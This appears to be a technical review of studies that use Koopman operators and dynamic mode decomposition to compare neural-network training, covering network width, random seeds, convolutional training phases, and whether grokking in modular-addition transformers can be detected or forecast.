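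## Comparing network widths, random seeds and convolutional architectures

After testing their method on optimisers, Redman and colleagues applied it to networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units that classify MNIST digits. The wider networks reached a lower loss, and the researchers wanted to know whether this came from extra capacity or from a change in how the networks train. Each network trained for one epoch by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 60 images. The study used 25 groups of ten runs for each width, or 750 runs in total, and produced 75 spectra.

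### Five, ten and forty hidden units

The spectra of the 5-unit and 40-unit networks did not overlap, and the 10-unit spectra were closer to the 40-unit spectra. Redman and colleagues conclude that the narrowest and widest networks have non-conjugate training dynamics. They also infer that going from 10 to 40 units lowers the loss mainly by adding capacity and less by changing how the network trains.

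The researchers compared the Wasserstein distances using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The differences they marked as significant had p-values below 0.01 or below 0.0001. These p-values indicate that a difference was consistent across networks, but they don't measure its size. If the samples were distances between pairs of networks, the values were not independent, which would make the p-values too small.

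The shuffle control showed no significant difference for either pair of widths, giving 81% for 10 against 40 units and 55% for 5 against 40. Redman and colleagues take the 81% as further evidence that 10 and 40 units are similar, but the percentage counts only ties and does not measure how far apart the spectra are. Only the distances and the plotted spectra therefore support a real difference between 5 and 40 units.

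The comparisons between widths also have a weakness, because the fits covered longer histories for narrower networks. If history length affects the eigenvalues, the 5-unit spectra should be further from the 40-unit spectra than the 10-unit spectra are, which is the order the experiment found.

Redman and colleagues obtained similar results with GeLU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation, using 10 initialisations instead of 25. A GeLU network meets the smoothness condition that ReLU's kink violates, so the kink probably does not cause the pattern. But they repeated the same analysis, so the result does not rule out an effect of the delays.

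### How much spectra vary between seeds

Redman and colleagues compared 25 separately initialised 40-unit networks. Some had nearly identical spectra, but across all 300 pairs, the distance was typically about the same as that between 10-unit and 40-unit networks.

They conclude that at least some initialisations have conjugate training dynamics. They had expected this because earlier research suggested that when the hidden units of two separately trained, sufficiently wide networks are put in a matching order, the loss does not rise along the straight line between their minima. That research is a weak reason to expect conjugacy because it concerns where training ends, and two runs with different learning rates can end at the same minimum and still have different eigenvalues.

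The comparison between seeds is more useful as a baseline for the width results. It suggests that a 10-unit network differs from a 40-unit network about as much as two 40-unit networks with different seeds differ. This is the best evidence for treating 10 and 40 units as similar, though it could also mean that variation between seeds hides a modest effect of width.

The comparison is missing the variation among the 5-unit networks. For example, each network might have a single eigenvalue, equal to 0.95 for every 40-unit network and spread evenly between 0.90 and 1.00 across the 5-unit networks. The average distance between the two groups would then be 0.025, even though both are centred on 0.95. Two 5-unit networks would be farther apart, at 0.033 on average. The narrower width would have made training less consistent without shifting the typical eigenvalue. A comparison of widths therefore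 needs the distances between networks of the same width, for every width, as well as those between networks of different widths.

### Does a wider network only add capacity?

Matching spectra for 10 and 40 units would not show that capacity explains the lower loss. In the Koopman expansion, a loss curve depends on the eigenvalues, the initial amount of each component, and the level at which the loss settles, and only that final level reflects capacity.

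The range of starting weights depends on network width in this experiment. Redman and colleagues used PyTorch, which by default draws a layer's weights from a range inversely proportional to the square root of its number of inputs. The output weights of a 5-unit network start between about −0.45 and 0.45, and those of a 40-unit network between about −0.16 and 0.16. Networks of different widths therefore start with different predictions and gradients.

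The final loss is also unknown, because one epoch is too short to show it. A component with an eigenvalue of 0.999 still has 37% of its starting size after 1,000 updates, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.998 has 14%. This difference in eigenvalues would barely change the Wasserstein distance, but it could produce quite different losses at the end of the epoch. Measuring capacity would require training networks of each width until their losses stopped falling, then comparing those losses.

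A much larger experiment suggests that a network's size can affect how fast it trains more than the path that training follows. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, other settings and seed. They recorded each network's class probabilities for all 50,000 training images about 70 times during its run. These probabilities mean the same thing in every network, so they can be compared directly across networks of any size.

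Mao and colleagues compared networks at equal progress instead of after equal numbers of updates, so that they wouldn't mistake a difference in speed for a difference in route. They measured progress from giving every class equal probability to being certain of every correct label. A residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) with 43.9 million parameters followed nearly the same route as one with 0.3 million, but made more progress per update.

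The eigenvalue test classes two training runs as having different dynamics if they follow the same path at different speeds. So if width changed the training speed of the MNIST networks, the spectra for 10 and 40 units should differ even if the networks learned the same things in the same order. In that case, an engineer asking whether the wider network "learned differently" might well conclude that it didn't.

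Redman (2025) discusses the two approaches together in *Shedding Light on the Blackbox*, describing earlier dynamical descriptions of training as coarse and the 2024 work as the first rigorous comparison. The 2024 work preserves timing, which Mao and colleagues deliberately removed. But their method has the advantage of using the same observables for every network, whereas the 2024 width study compares output layers of different sizes.

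### Width and the learning rate

Redman and colleagues used the same learning rate for every width, which may make the comparison unfair. Suppose the hidden layer is fixed and only the output weights train, to reduce the squared error on a single example. Each update multiplies the error by the eigenvalue 1 − ηS, where η is the learning rate and S is the sum of the hidden units' squared activations. If each unit contributes 0.05 to S and η is 0.1, the eigenvalue is 0.975 with 5 units, 0.95 with 10 and 0.8 with 40. Cutting the learning rate to 0.025 for the 40-unit network gives it the same eigenvalue as the 10-unit network.

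In this example, the 10-unit network is closer to the 5-unit network than to the 40-unit one, the opposite of what Redman and colleagues found. So the learning rate alone probably doesn't explain their result, but it can hide or create differences between widths.

*The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) reports the same problem in a physics application. Widening a network's two hidden layers from 25 and 20 units to 500 each raised the leading eigenvalues of its tangent kernel, a matrix that determines how fast the different parts of the prediction error shrink. The learning rate had to fall from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ to keep training stable. According to the paper, the fair comparison is to plot the loss against the number of epochs multiplied by the learning rate.

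The effect of width also depends on how one scales the weights. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) compares two scaling schemes at a fixed learning rate. Hidden features change less in wider networks under the neural tangent kernel parameterisation, but at about the same rate at every width under the mean-field parameterisation.

When the scaling keeps this rate constant, networks of different widths train very similarly once they are wide enough. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) shows their loss curves converging as width grows, including for a convolutional network. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) finds that wide networks also make similar predictions on individual test examples. On harder tasks, such as ImageNet and language modelling, differences grow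 later in training. Random variation between narrow networks causes part of the gap. Averaging several narrow networks removes that part, but the average still performs worse than one wide network.

These findings make it plausible that spectra stop changing beyond some width, but they don't show that 10 units is wide enough. Redman and colleagues link their width result to research on "lazy" training, in which the weights of a very wide network barely move and the network behaves like a linear model. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a two-layer network stays close to a linear model early in training if, among other conditions, its width is somewhat greater than its number of inputs. A network trained on MNIST images has 784 inputs, almost 20 times the 40-unit width of the largest network in the 2024 study. The theorem therefore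 gives no reason to expect nearly linear training at that width, though it doesn't rule it out.

### The 2026 checks on widths up to 1,024

In 2026, Wang and colleagues repeated the fully connected experiments with 5, 40, 256 and 1,024 hidden units and 25 independent seeds per width. They summarised the distribution of a quantity computed from the network's outputs by 19 quantiles, the values below which 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the distribution lies. This summary has 19 values at every width, so they could use a delay length of 4 for every network and avoid the unequal histories in the 2024 study.

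Of the factors tested, width had the clearest effect, with visibly larger distances between widths than between seeds of the same width. Changing the seed made little difference at any of the four widths. Altering the initial weights of a 40-unit network by 0.1% also made little difference, with either stochastic gradient descent or AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. Switching from ReLU to GeLU had a small effect at 256 units and a larger one at 40. None of the differences between seeds, altered copies or activations exceeded the shuffle baseline, though that baseline is a weak test for the reasons already given.

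Wang and colleagues' comparisons are good support for the general claim that width affects training spectra, because they use different observables and a different way of choosing the runs. They do not test the inference about capacity, because they include no 10-unit networks. They are also described only in words, without numerical tables. The 2024 claim that the dynamics stop changing at around 10 units would be hard to maintain if networks with 40, 256 and 1,024 units differed from one another about as much as those with 5 and 40 do. It would be much more plausible if only the 5-unit networks differed from the rest.

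Wider networks also tended to have a smaller reconstruction residual, which is the linear model's relative error in reproducing a window of training. They tended to have a lower effective rank too, which is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the recorded signal. Some of the distance between narrow and wide networks may therefore come from less reliable eigenvalues in the narrow ones. In a few windows the effective rank was below ten, but Wang and colleagues still kept ten eigenvalues so that all the spectra had the same size. The extra eigenvalues in those windows describe very little of the training.

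The AdamW results need particular care because Wang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.1 for both optimisers, which is very high for AdamW. Each of its first steps moves most weights by roughly that amount, while the output weights of a 40-unit network start within 0.16 of zero.

The experiments also included a small convolutional network with either 32 or 64 channels, which play much the same role as hidden units. Each setting was trained on CIFAR-10 for five epochs with two seeds. Doubling the channels lowered the peak residual from 0.619 to 0.565 with AdamW and from 0.595 to 0.528 with stochastic gradient descent, a change in the same direction as in the MNIST results. But at these peaks, the linear model leaves more than half of the signal unexplained by this measure, so the eigenvalues from those windows are not worth comparing.

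### The first epoch of convolutional training

For convolutional networks, Redman and colleagues compared different stages of the same training run as well as different networks. They trained LeNet on MNIST and the deeper ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, both with a learning rate of 0.0012 and batches of 60 images. They then measured the distance between the spectra of every pair of 100-update windows in the first epoch.

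In both networks, the first 100 updates had the most distinctive spectrum. The spectra for updates 600 to 699 and 700 to 799 were close together, and Redman and colleagues conclude that the dynamics settle after about 700 updates. Between updates 100 and 700, the spectrum of ResNet-20 changed more than that of LeNet.

The evidence for settling is weak for ResNet-20 because only the last two of eight full windows were similar. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 60 has 834 updates, enough for only eight full windows. A second analysis, which fitted one spectrum to each of the first 20 epochs, shows a longer trend. The first epoch was the most distinctive for both networks, and neighbouring epochs became steadily more alike, especially from epoch 13 onwards.

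Redman and colleagues interpret these patterns as transitions from one class of equivalent dynamics to another. However, a gradual slowdown would look much the same. Take a component that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Its size is multiplied by t/(t+1) at each update, and this factor at the middle of a window gives a rough idea of the eigenvalue that a fit would find:

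| Window | Approximate eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 0–99 | 0.9804 |
| 100–199 | 0.9934 |
| 200–299 | 0.9960 |
| 600–699 | 0.9985 |
| 700–799 | 0.9987 |

The first two windows are more than 60 times as far apart as the last two. The late windows are almost the same, even though the component follows one formula throughout, with no transition. The distances would show distinct phases in real training only if they departed from this smooth pattern, for example by rising again partway through the epoch.

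### Agreement with earlier timelines

Redman and colleagues say their results agree with the timeline in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020). Frankle and colleagues tracked gradients, weights and accuracy over the first 4,000 updates of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and described three phases. In roughly the first ten updates, gradients are very large and many weights change sign. Over about the next 500, accuracy improves quickly, while gradient size falls to a minimum near update 200, then rises and levels off by update 500. After that, most quantities keep moving in the same direction but more slowly.

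In both studies, training changes fastest at the start and slows within several hundred updates, but a closer match is hard to establish. The first phase described by Frankle and colleagues takes up only a tenth of the first Koopman window, so a fit to that window can't separate it from what follows. Similar numbers of updates also don't necessarily mean similar stages of learning, because the training differed. Frankle and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 images. Their network had trained on 64,000 images after 500 updates, while the ResNet-20 of Redman and colleagues had trained on 42,000 after 700.

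The dip in gradient size near update 200 would be a better target for the Koopman method, since a simple slowdown does not produce one. Frankle and colleagues also found a change with practical consequences when they repeatedly removed a trained network's smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at an earlier update, and retrained it. With 16.8% of its weights left, the network could match the full one if they reset the weights to update 500 or later, with essentially no further benefit beyond update 2,000. If the spectrum changed during the same period under the same training settings, that would be stronger evidence of a real phase than rough agreement on timing.

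"Early phase" has no agreed meaning. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) lists earlier estimates of its length on the CIFAR datasets, which range from 10–20 epochs to 25–100 epochs depending on what researchers measured. All are far longer than the part of the first epoch in which Redman and colleagues found their transitions.

### Separating the architecture from the dataset

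LeNet and ResNet-20 had visibly different spectra in the plotted windows. In the first four windows, the shuffle control gave 2%, 2%, 0% and 4%, which Redman and colleagues count as statistically significant. The plots and these percentages make it likely that the fitted spectra really differ.

Redman and colleagues conclude that the exact training dynamics are specific to the architecture. Their experiment can't support this, because they trained LeNet only on MNIST and ResNet-20 only on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles are harder to classify than MNIST's handwritten digits, and this alone could change how the weights move. Using the same learning rate for both networks doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the training settings came from earlier work on LeNet and may suit ResNet-20 less well.

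Other research suggests that both factors matter. Mao and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and found that architecture separated training routes the most, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Runs with different seeds followed very similar routes. But all the architectures stayed close to the same low-dimensional surface in the space of predictions, and three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between about 150,000 recorded models. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) argues from linear models that this surface has few dimensions because the task does. If so, changing the dataset could change the dynamics of every architecture trained on it.

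Training each network on both datasets would separate the effect of architecture from the effect of the dataset. Padding the MNIST images from 28×28 to 32×32 pixels and copying them into three colour channels would give both datasets the same format. Suppose LeNet on MNIST and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 are 0.10 apart per eigenvalue. If LeNet on CIFAR-10 is 0.09 from LeNet on MNIST but only 0.01 from ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the dataset accounts for most of the difference. If those two distances are swapped, the architecture accounts for most of it. Training ResNet-20 on MNIST as well would show whether the effect of architecture is the same on both datasets. Each combination should also be trained at several learning rates, in case a single rate favours one network.

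The experiment would need more than the three initialisations per network that Redman and colleagues used. There are only ten ways to split six networks into two groups of three, so a test that shuffles the group labels cannot give a p-value below 10%. With four networks in each group the minimum is about 3%, and with five it is 0.8%.

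## Comparing transformers that grok with transformers that do not

Redman and colleagues' comparison of LeNet with ResNet-20 changed both the architecture and the dataset. In their last experiment, they kept both fixed and compared two groups of transformers learning the same task, one that groks and one that generalises without the delay. The groups differ in a constraint on the size of the weights.

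### Modular addition and the weight norm

The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 70 + 50 gives 7. Training typically uses about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the rest test whether the network has learned the rule or only memorised answers.

*Grokking Modular Addition* describes the usual network for this task, a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and no layer normalisation (a step that rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size). In one training run from 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a one-layer transformer passed 99% accuracy on its training pairs at epoch 136. It then stayed near chance on the other pairs for thousands of epochs before abruptly generalising.

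Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained networks at various fixed norms and plotted the final losses against the norm. The training loss is L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point in a middle range. So at large norms, many solutions fit the training data but not the test data. Redman and colleagues describe the two losses as misaligned at these norms.

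A network that starts above the middle range soon fits its training data, which leaves almost no gradient. After that, only weight decay changes the network, by slowly shrinking its weights. If this explanation is right, halving the weight decay should double the wait before the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues found roughly that relation in transformers over about two orders of magnitude.

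Transformers trained on modular addition grok even from ordinary starting weights because memorising the pairs takes a larger weight norm than computing the rule. In Liu and colleagues' transformer, the norm rose, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its starting value as the network generalised. To remove the delay before generalisation, they started a transformer at 0.8 times the usual norm and rescaled its weights after every update to keep the norm there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

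### The weight-norm account since 2025

Later work has not overturned that last result but explains it differently. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the cross-entropy loss, a standard choice for classification. Once a network classifies every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by growing its weights, which makes all its outputs larger without changing its answers. Without weight decay, the outputs eventually become so large that rounding errors make the loss exactly zero, and learning stops.

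Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function inside the loss with a slower-growing one, and networks grokked without weight decay while their norms rose substantially. So grokking does not require a falling norm. They also built an optimiser, ⊥Grad, that removes from each gradient the component along the current weights. A transformer trained this way on modular subtraction reached full test accuracy within 400 updates, without overfitting first.

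This suggests another way to interpret the *Omnigrok* constraint. Rescaling the weights after a small update also cancels nearly all movement in the direction of the weight vector, so the constraint might work by preventing useless growth in the weights, regardless of their norm.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, have evidence that the level matters too. They let networks memorise their training pairs, then held the norm at different multiples of the value at which unconstrained networks grok. The table gives the median number of updates before test accuracy reached 90%, for a fully connected network and for a one-layer attention model without layer normalisation:

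| Held norm (1 = norm at which free runs grok) | Fully connected | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | not run |

Up to 1.15, each increase of 0.1 roughly doubles the wait in the fully connected network and multiplies it by almost five in the attention model. The constraint prevents overall growth in all these runs, so this can't explain the differences between them. Layer normalisation mostly removes the effect because the size of the weights no longer determines the size of the signals.

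These results are also evidence against a fixed norm threshold for grokking. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width had similar norms when they grokked, and interpreted this as a level below which the general solution becomes accessible. Truong and colleagues' free runs also grok at a nearly constant norm. But their held runs generalise both above and below that norm, so it is better understood as the level to which weight decay has brought the norm by the time a free network generalises.

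Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, and Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, describe the slow phase more exactly for training with very small weight decay. They prove that after a network has fitted its data, it drifts through the solutions that still fit, in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest. Neither proof covers the usual transformer experiment. Musat assumes squared error, and Boursier and colleagues exclude classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because the weights of such classifiers would grow forever without weight decay. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) nevertheless equates this drift with grokking, which is too strong because Prieto and colleagues' networks grokked without weight decay.

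One can work out the Koopman spectrum of Musat's smallest example by hand. A model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains on a single fact, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this fact, but only (1, 1) adds other numbers correctly. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach about (0, 2), and weight decay then moves them slowly to about (1, 1).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.598 for the sum of the weights and 0.998 for their difference. The sum's distance from its final value halves in under two updates, while the difference takes about 346 updates to halve. Without weight decay the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 1, so the model stays at (0, 2) and never learns to add. Weight decay lowers each eigenvalue by only 0.002, but that is enough for the model to generalise late in training.

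### The first 100 updates

Redman and colleagues tested whether the norm constraint changes how a transformer trains, using the *Omnigrok* code and settings. One group of transformers trained normally and grokked, while the other trained with a constant norm. Each group had 200 runs, with ten nearby runs for each of 20 random initialisations.

They recorded more than 65,000 weights, which they describe as running from the last hidden layer to the output. In the *Omnigrok* transformer, 512 hidden units feed an internal signal of 128 numbers through 65,536 weights. The matrix that turns this signal into scores for the possible answers has only about 14,500 weights. They therefore probably recorded the outgoing weights of the hidden units, not the weights that produce the final scores.

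Redman and colleagues projected the recorded weights onto ten principal components and added 32 delays. If they counted delays as they did for the optimisers, each vector has 330 numbers and each run has 67 pairs of successive vectors.

The comparison covers the first 100 updates because, in the period before a transformer groks, its training accuracy is already high and its weights barely change. Comparing later updates would have shown a difference between the two groups for that reason alone. Over the first 100 updates, the test losses of the two groups were almost the same.

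The constrained transformers had a complex pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle, while the unconstrained ones had a pair outside it. Redman and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training are not conjugate. They suggest that the constraint makes training more stable, perhaps by selecting a better subnetwork to train. They plot the eigenvalues but give no Wasserstein distance or shuffle percentage for this experiment, so it is hard to tell whether the difference exceeds ordinary variation between seeds.

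Redman and colleagues were concerned that the constrained transformers learn more slowly and still have a higher training loss after 100 updates, so they extended the constrained recordings to 200 updates and left the unconstrained ones at 100. (Their main text reverses the groups, but the appendix and the figure agree on this version.) The training losses were then closer but did not quite match, and they varied more between seeds. The constrained pair was still on the unit circle, and the unconstrained pair was still outside it.

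This makes it less likely that the contrast merely reflects how far each group has got in training. However, the control compares 200 updates with 100, and fitted eigenvalues can depend on the length of the window. A useful additional control would shorten the unconstrained recordings instead, stopping each one when its training loss equals that of the constrained transformers at update 100.

### Grokking or the constraint?

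Every update in the constrained group includes an extra step that rescales the weights. The two groups therefore follow different maps whether or not either groks, and the extra step alone could produce the observed contrast.

If each update to a system with two weights turns the weight vector by 5 degrees and lengthens it by 1%, the system's eigenvalues are 1.01(cos 5° ± i sin 5°), a complex pair just outside the unit circle. If the vector is also rescaled to its original length after every update, it moves around a circle, and the eigenvalues become cos 5° ± i sin 5°, a pair exactly on the unit circle. This system shows the pattern that Redman and colleagues found, even though it has no data and nothing to generalise.

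Real transformers are more complicated, but the same mechanism could operate in them. Their norm rises while they memorise, and in Truong and colleagues' fully connected networks it peaked at around update 340. The first 100 updates probably fall within a similar period of growth. Constraining the total norm prevents the network as a whole from growing in this way. The recorded matrix can still grow while others shrink, so the constraint does not force every fitted eigenvalue onto the circle, but it does push them towards it.

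The constraint also makes the norm an observable that never changes during training, so its Koopman eigenvalue is exactly 1, whatever the task or outcome. If Redman and colleagues kept the published *Omnigrok* setting, the constrained transformers also started with weights 20% smaller, which is another difference between the groups.

Even the complex pairs may not represent real oscillations, because noise can split a repeated eigenvalue into a complex pair, as in the earlier momentum example. A weight that drifts steadily has the repeated eigenvalue 1, and an equally small error in the fit can turn this into 1 ± 0.01i. That pair is practically on the unit circle and implies an oscillation with a period of about 628 updates, which is indistinguishable from a drift in a recording of 100 updates. Whether the transformers' pairs represent real oscillations depends on their angles.

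The claim of non-conjugacy also has the problem described earlier, that the theorem assumes a stable fixed point and so does not cover growing modes. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the recorded weights moved differently in the two groups during the first 100 or 200 updates.

### Comparisons that would separate the two

Redman and colleagues compared a free norm and a long delay with a fixed norm and no delay. Two other combinations are possible, and all four together would separate the constraint from grokking:

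| | Long delay | Little or no delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm free** | Ordinary training on 30% of the pairs | Ordinary training on most of the pairs |
| **Norm held** | Norm held at a high value | Norm held at a low value |

The method is detecting the constraint if the eigenvalues differ mainly between the rows, and something related to the delay if they differ mainly between the columns.

Truong and colleagues' work shows that the bottom row is feasible. Their attention model took about 100 times as long to generalise with its norm held at 1.15 as with it held at 0.85, and the kind of update was the same in both cases. They started holding the norm only after memorisation, so a comparison of the first 100 updates would have to hold it from the start. If each run keeps its own starting norm, the same rule applies to every run, and the norm is part of the starting point.

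For the top row, the researcher can vary the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues estimate that transformers must train on at least about 25% of the pairs to generalise on addition modulo 113. The delay is long slightly above that fraction and shrinks as the fraction increases. Prieto and colleagues note that training and test performance improve together when there is enough data.

Varying the data would also resolve an ambiguity in the phrase "do not grok", which can describe a network that generalises promptly or one that memorises its training pairs and never generalises. The constrained transformers in the 2024 experiment generalise promptly. Anyone forecasting grokking would mainly want to distinguish a permanent failure to generalise from a long delay, and the experiment contains no permanent failures.

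This comparison is also imperfect, because changing the training data changes the map T, and the spectrum might shift with the amount of data for reasons unconnected with grokking. Training on 20%, 22%, 24% and so on would help show whether the eigenvalues drift smoothly or change where generalisation first becomes possible. A difference between 20% and 80% would be much less informative.

Another option is to change the operation while keeping the optimiser and the amount of data fixed. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on six operations modulo 97, using half of the pairs for training. The transformers grokked four of the operations, including addition after about 2,900 updates and multiplication after about 2,600. They did not grok a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab, where test accuracy never passed 78%. Xu did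 not fit Koopman operators, but the same six operations would make a good test for them, without a norm constraint to confound the result.

Changing only the starting weights looks less promising. Truong and colleagues started fully connected networks at a low weight norm and then trained them freely. The norm returned to its usual course, and the networks grokked at about the usual time.

### Can early training reveal that a network will grok?

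Redman and colleagues suggest that their result may make it possible to identify grokking before it happens. They tested whether two groups of runs with known treatments have different eigenvalues. They did not predict from the first 100 updates of a new run whether it would grok and then check the prediction, nor did they try to predict when a run would grok. Their experiment required no prediction, because anyone who imposes the constraint already knows which group a run belongs to.

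The first 100 updates may not always show whether a transformer will grok. Boursier and colleagues prove that over any fixed stretch of early training, a run with weight decay becomes indistinguishable from one without it as the weight decay approaches zero. Yet the run with weight decay may grok while the other never generalises, as in Musat's example. This limit does not directly apply to the *Omnigrok* transformers, which have a different loss and fairly strong weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the decay alone would shrink the weights by almost 10% over 100 updates. But the result does mean that a forecast could work in one setting and fail in another.

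Changes made later in training can also affect when a transformer generalises. Truong and colleagues' matched runs had identical weights until after memorisation, then generalised between 1,492 and 27,925 updates into training, depending on the norm at which the researchers held the weights. A forecast from the first updates can't account for later changes to the settings, so it could apply only to runs whose settings stay fixed.

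Xu's experiments show why a forecast of grokking should also be tested on runs that never grok. Xu applied two gradient updates in both possible orders and measured how far apart the resulting weights were, which indicates how curved the loss is nearby. At a learning rate of 0.001, this distance began to grow 600 to 1,600 updates before generalisation, which is useful warning for networks that grok after about 1,900 to 3,400 updates. However, it also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two operations that never grokked, so a study of successful runs alone would have made the signal look much more reliable than it is.

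A fair test of the Koopman forecast would fix the prediction rule on one set of seeds and apply it to new ones, all trained with the same update rule. It would measure how many grokking runs the forecast identifies and how many other runs it wrongly predicts will grok. The forecast should also do better than simpler predictors, such as the training loss or the weight norm at update 100. Wang and colleagues later worked on a different problem, using the network's output probabilities to locate the transition within a run.

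## Locating the grokking transition within a single run

The dynamics of training can also change partway through a run. Wang and colleagues want to find when a transformer moves from memorising to generalising, using signals other than its test accuracy. They divide each run into windows, fit DMD to each one, and look for windows that the fitted model reproduces badly.

Their main experiments use two-layer transformers that learn addition modulo 97 from 40% of the possible pairs and train for up to 6,000 updates. They date the onset of grokking to the first update at which test accuracy crosses 99%. This happens after about 3,400 updates on average with a weight decay of 1, and after about 1,500 with a weight decay of 2. The runs with a weight decay of 2 show no pronounced delay, so the detection test excludes them.

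### From output probabilities to a residual

Every two updates, Wang and colleagues record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each of the same 100 training examples. They summarise these values with the 19 quantiles used in their width experiments. If the 5% quantile is −2, for instance, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 14% or less on roughly five of the examples.

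An average loss would reduce the 100 values to one number, while the quantiles show whether a few examples lag behind the rest. They don't show which examples lag, because the recording would stay the same if two examples swapped their log-probabilities.

Quantiles also make the Wasserstein distance easy to compute. Pairing the smallest number in one set with the smallest in the other, the next with the next, and so on moves one set onto the other with the least total movement. The distance between two sets of outputs is therefore an ordinary distance between sorted lists, and the quantiles can serve as coordinates for DMD. This works only when each output is a single number, because points in several dimensions have no such order.

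Each window covers 500 updates, or 250 recordings. Wang and colleagues stack successive recordings into delay vectors, fit DMD and keep ten modes. They report stacking 4 recordings per vector in their main settings and 32 in a check of window length, so a vector has either 76 or 608 numbers. With 608, a window supplies only about 218 pairs of successive vectors, which a full matrix could normally fit exactly. Any reconstruction error would then come from keeping only ten modes.

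The reconstruction residual compares the recorded vectors ξ(t) with the model's vectors ξ̂(t):

residual² = Σ |ξ(t) − ξ̂(t)|² / Σ |ξ(t)|²

The reconstruction starts from the window's first vector and applies the eigenvalues repeatedly, so small errors can build up. It is therefore a stricter check than the one-step residual that Sakata and colleagues use.

### Why a poor fit can indicate a transition

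The residual rises when no single linear rule fits the whole window. A fast change alone does not raise it. For example, if a quantity halves at every step, a linear model with the eigenvalue 0.5 reproduces it perfectly.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1, shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for four steps and then grows by a factor of 1.1 for four more. Either half alone would give a residual of zero. The best single multiplier for the whole window is about 0.99, with a residual of about 20%. Judged by the multiplier alone, the quantity would seem to have barely changed, although it fell by a third and then almost recovered.

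The eigenvalues of such a window are unreliable. In the same example, the fitted value of 0.99 describes neither half. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret a window's eigenvalues only when its residual is low, and otherwise treat the residual as the signal. This rules out comparing the eigenvalues before, during and after grokking, because they are least reliable during the transition.

Noise and changes unrelated to generalisation can also raise the residual. DMD predicts better than a forecast of no change, so it is probably not fitting only noise, but this doesn't show that a high residual means grokking.

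### The held-out test

An alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two successive windows. Wang and colleagues chose this rule as a rough heuristic, then applied it to 17 runs with new random seeds. Five of these runs grokked and 12 did not. The table also shows two rules that need only one window:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected before onset | False alarms | Median lead in updates |
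|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

The chosen rule detected four of the five grokking runs; in the fifth, the alarm came after onset. The 95% interval is 28% to 99.5% for the detection rate and 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate. If alarms were unrelated to grokking, at least four detections would occur about 28% of the time.

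The median lead of 1,068 updates (95% interval 142 to 2,426) covers only the four successful detections. Including the late alarm lowers the median to 574. The lead is the number of updates between the alarm and 99% test accuracy, which is near the end of the rise, so an alarm with a short lead could come when test accuracy is already visibly climbing.

Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.933, with a 95% interval of 0.750 to 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards. The 5 grokking and 12 non-grokking runs make 60 pairs, and the grokking run scored higher in 56 of them.

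This AUROC is too high to come from the same ranking as the alarms, because a score that detects only 40% of grokking runs at a false-alarm rate of 25% can have an AUROC of at most 0.85. The difference is probably due to timing. An alarm after onset counts as a miss, but when whole runs are ranked, a rise in the residual at any point can raise a run's rank. The AUROC is therefore evidence that the residual differs between the groups, but only weak evidence that it gives early warning.

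The run counts imply that the groups also differ in weight decay, which was 1 in the five grokking runs and below 1 in all 12 non-grokking runs. This setting alone would have separated the groups perfectly, without recording anything. The 2024 comparison of transformers had much the same problem, since the norm constraint alone identified the group. A better test would compare grokking and non-grokking runs with the same weight decay.

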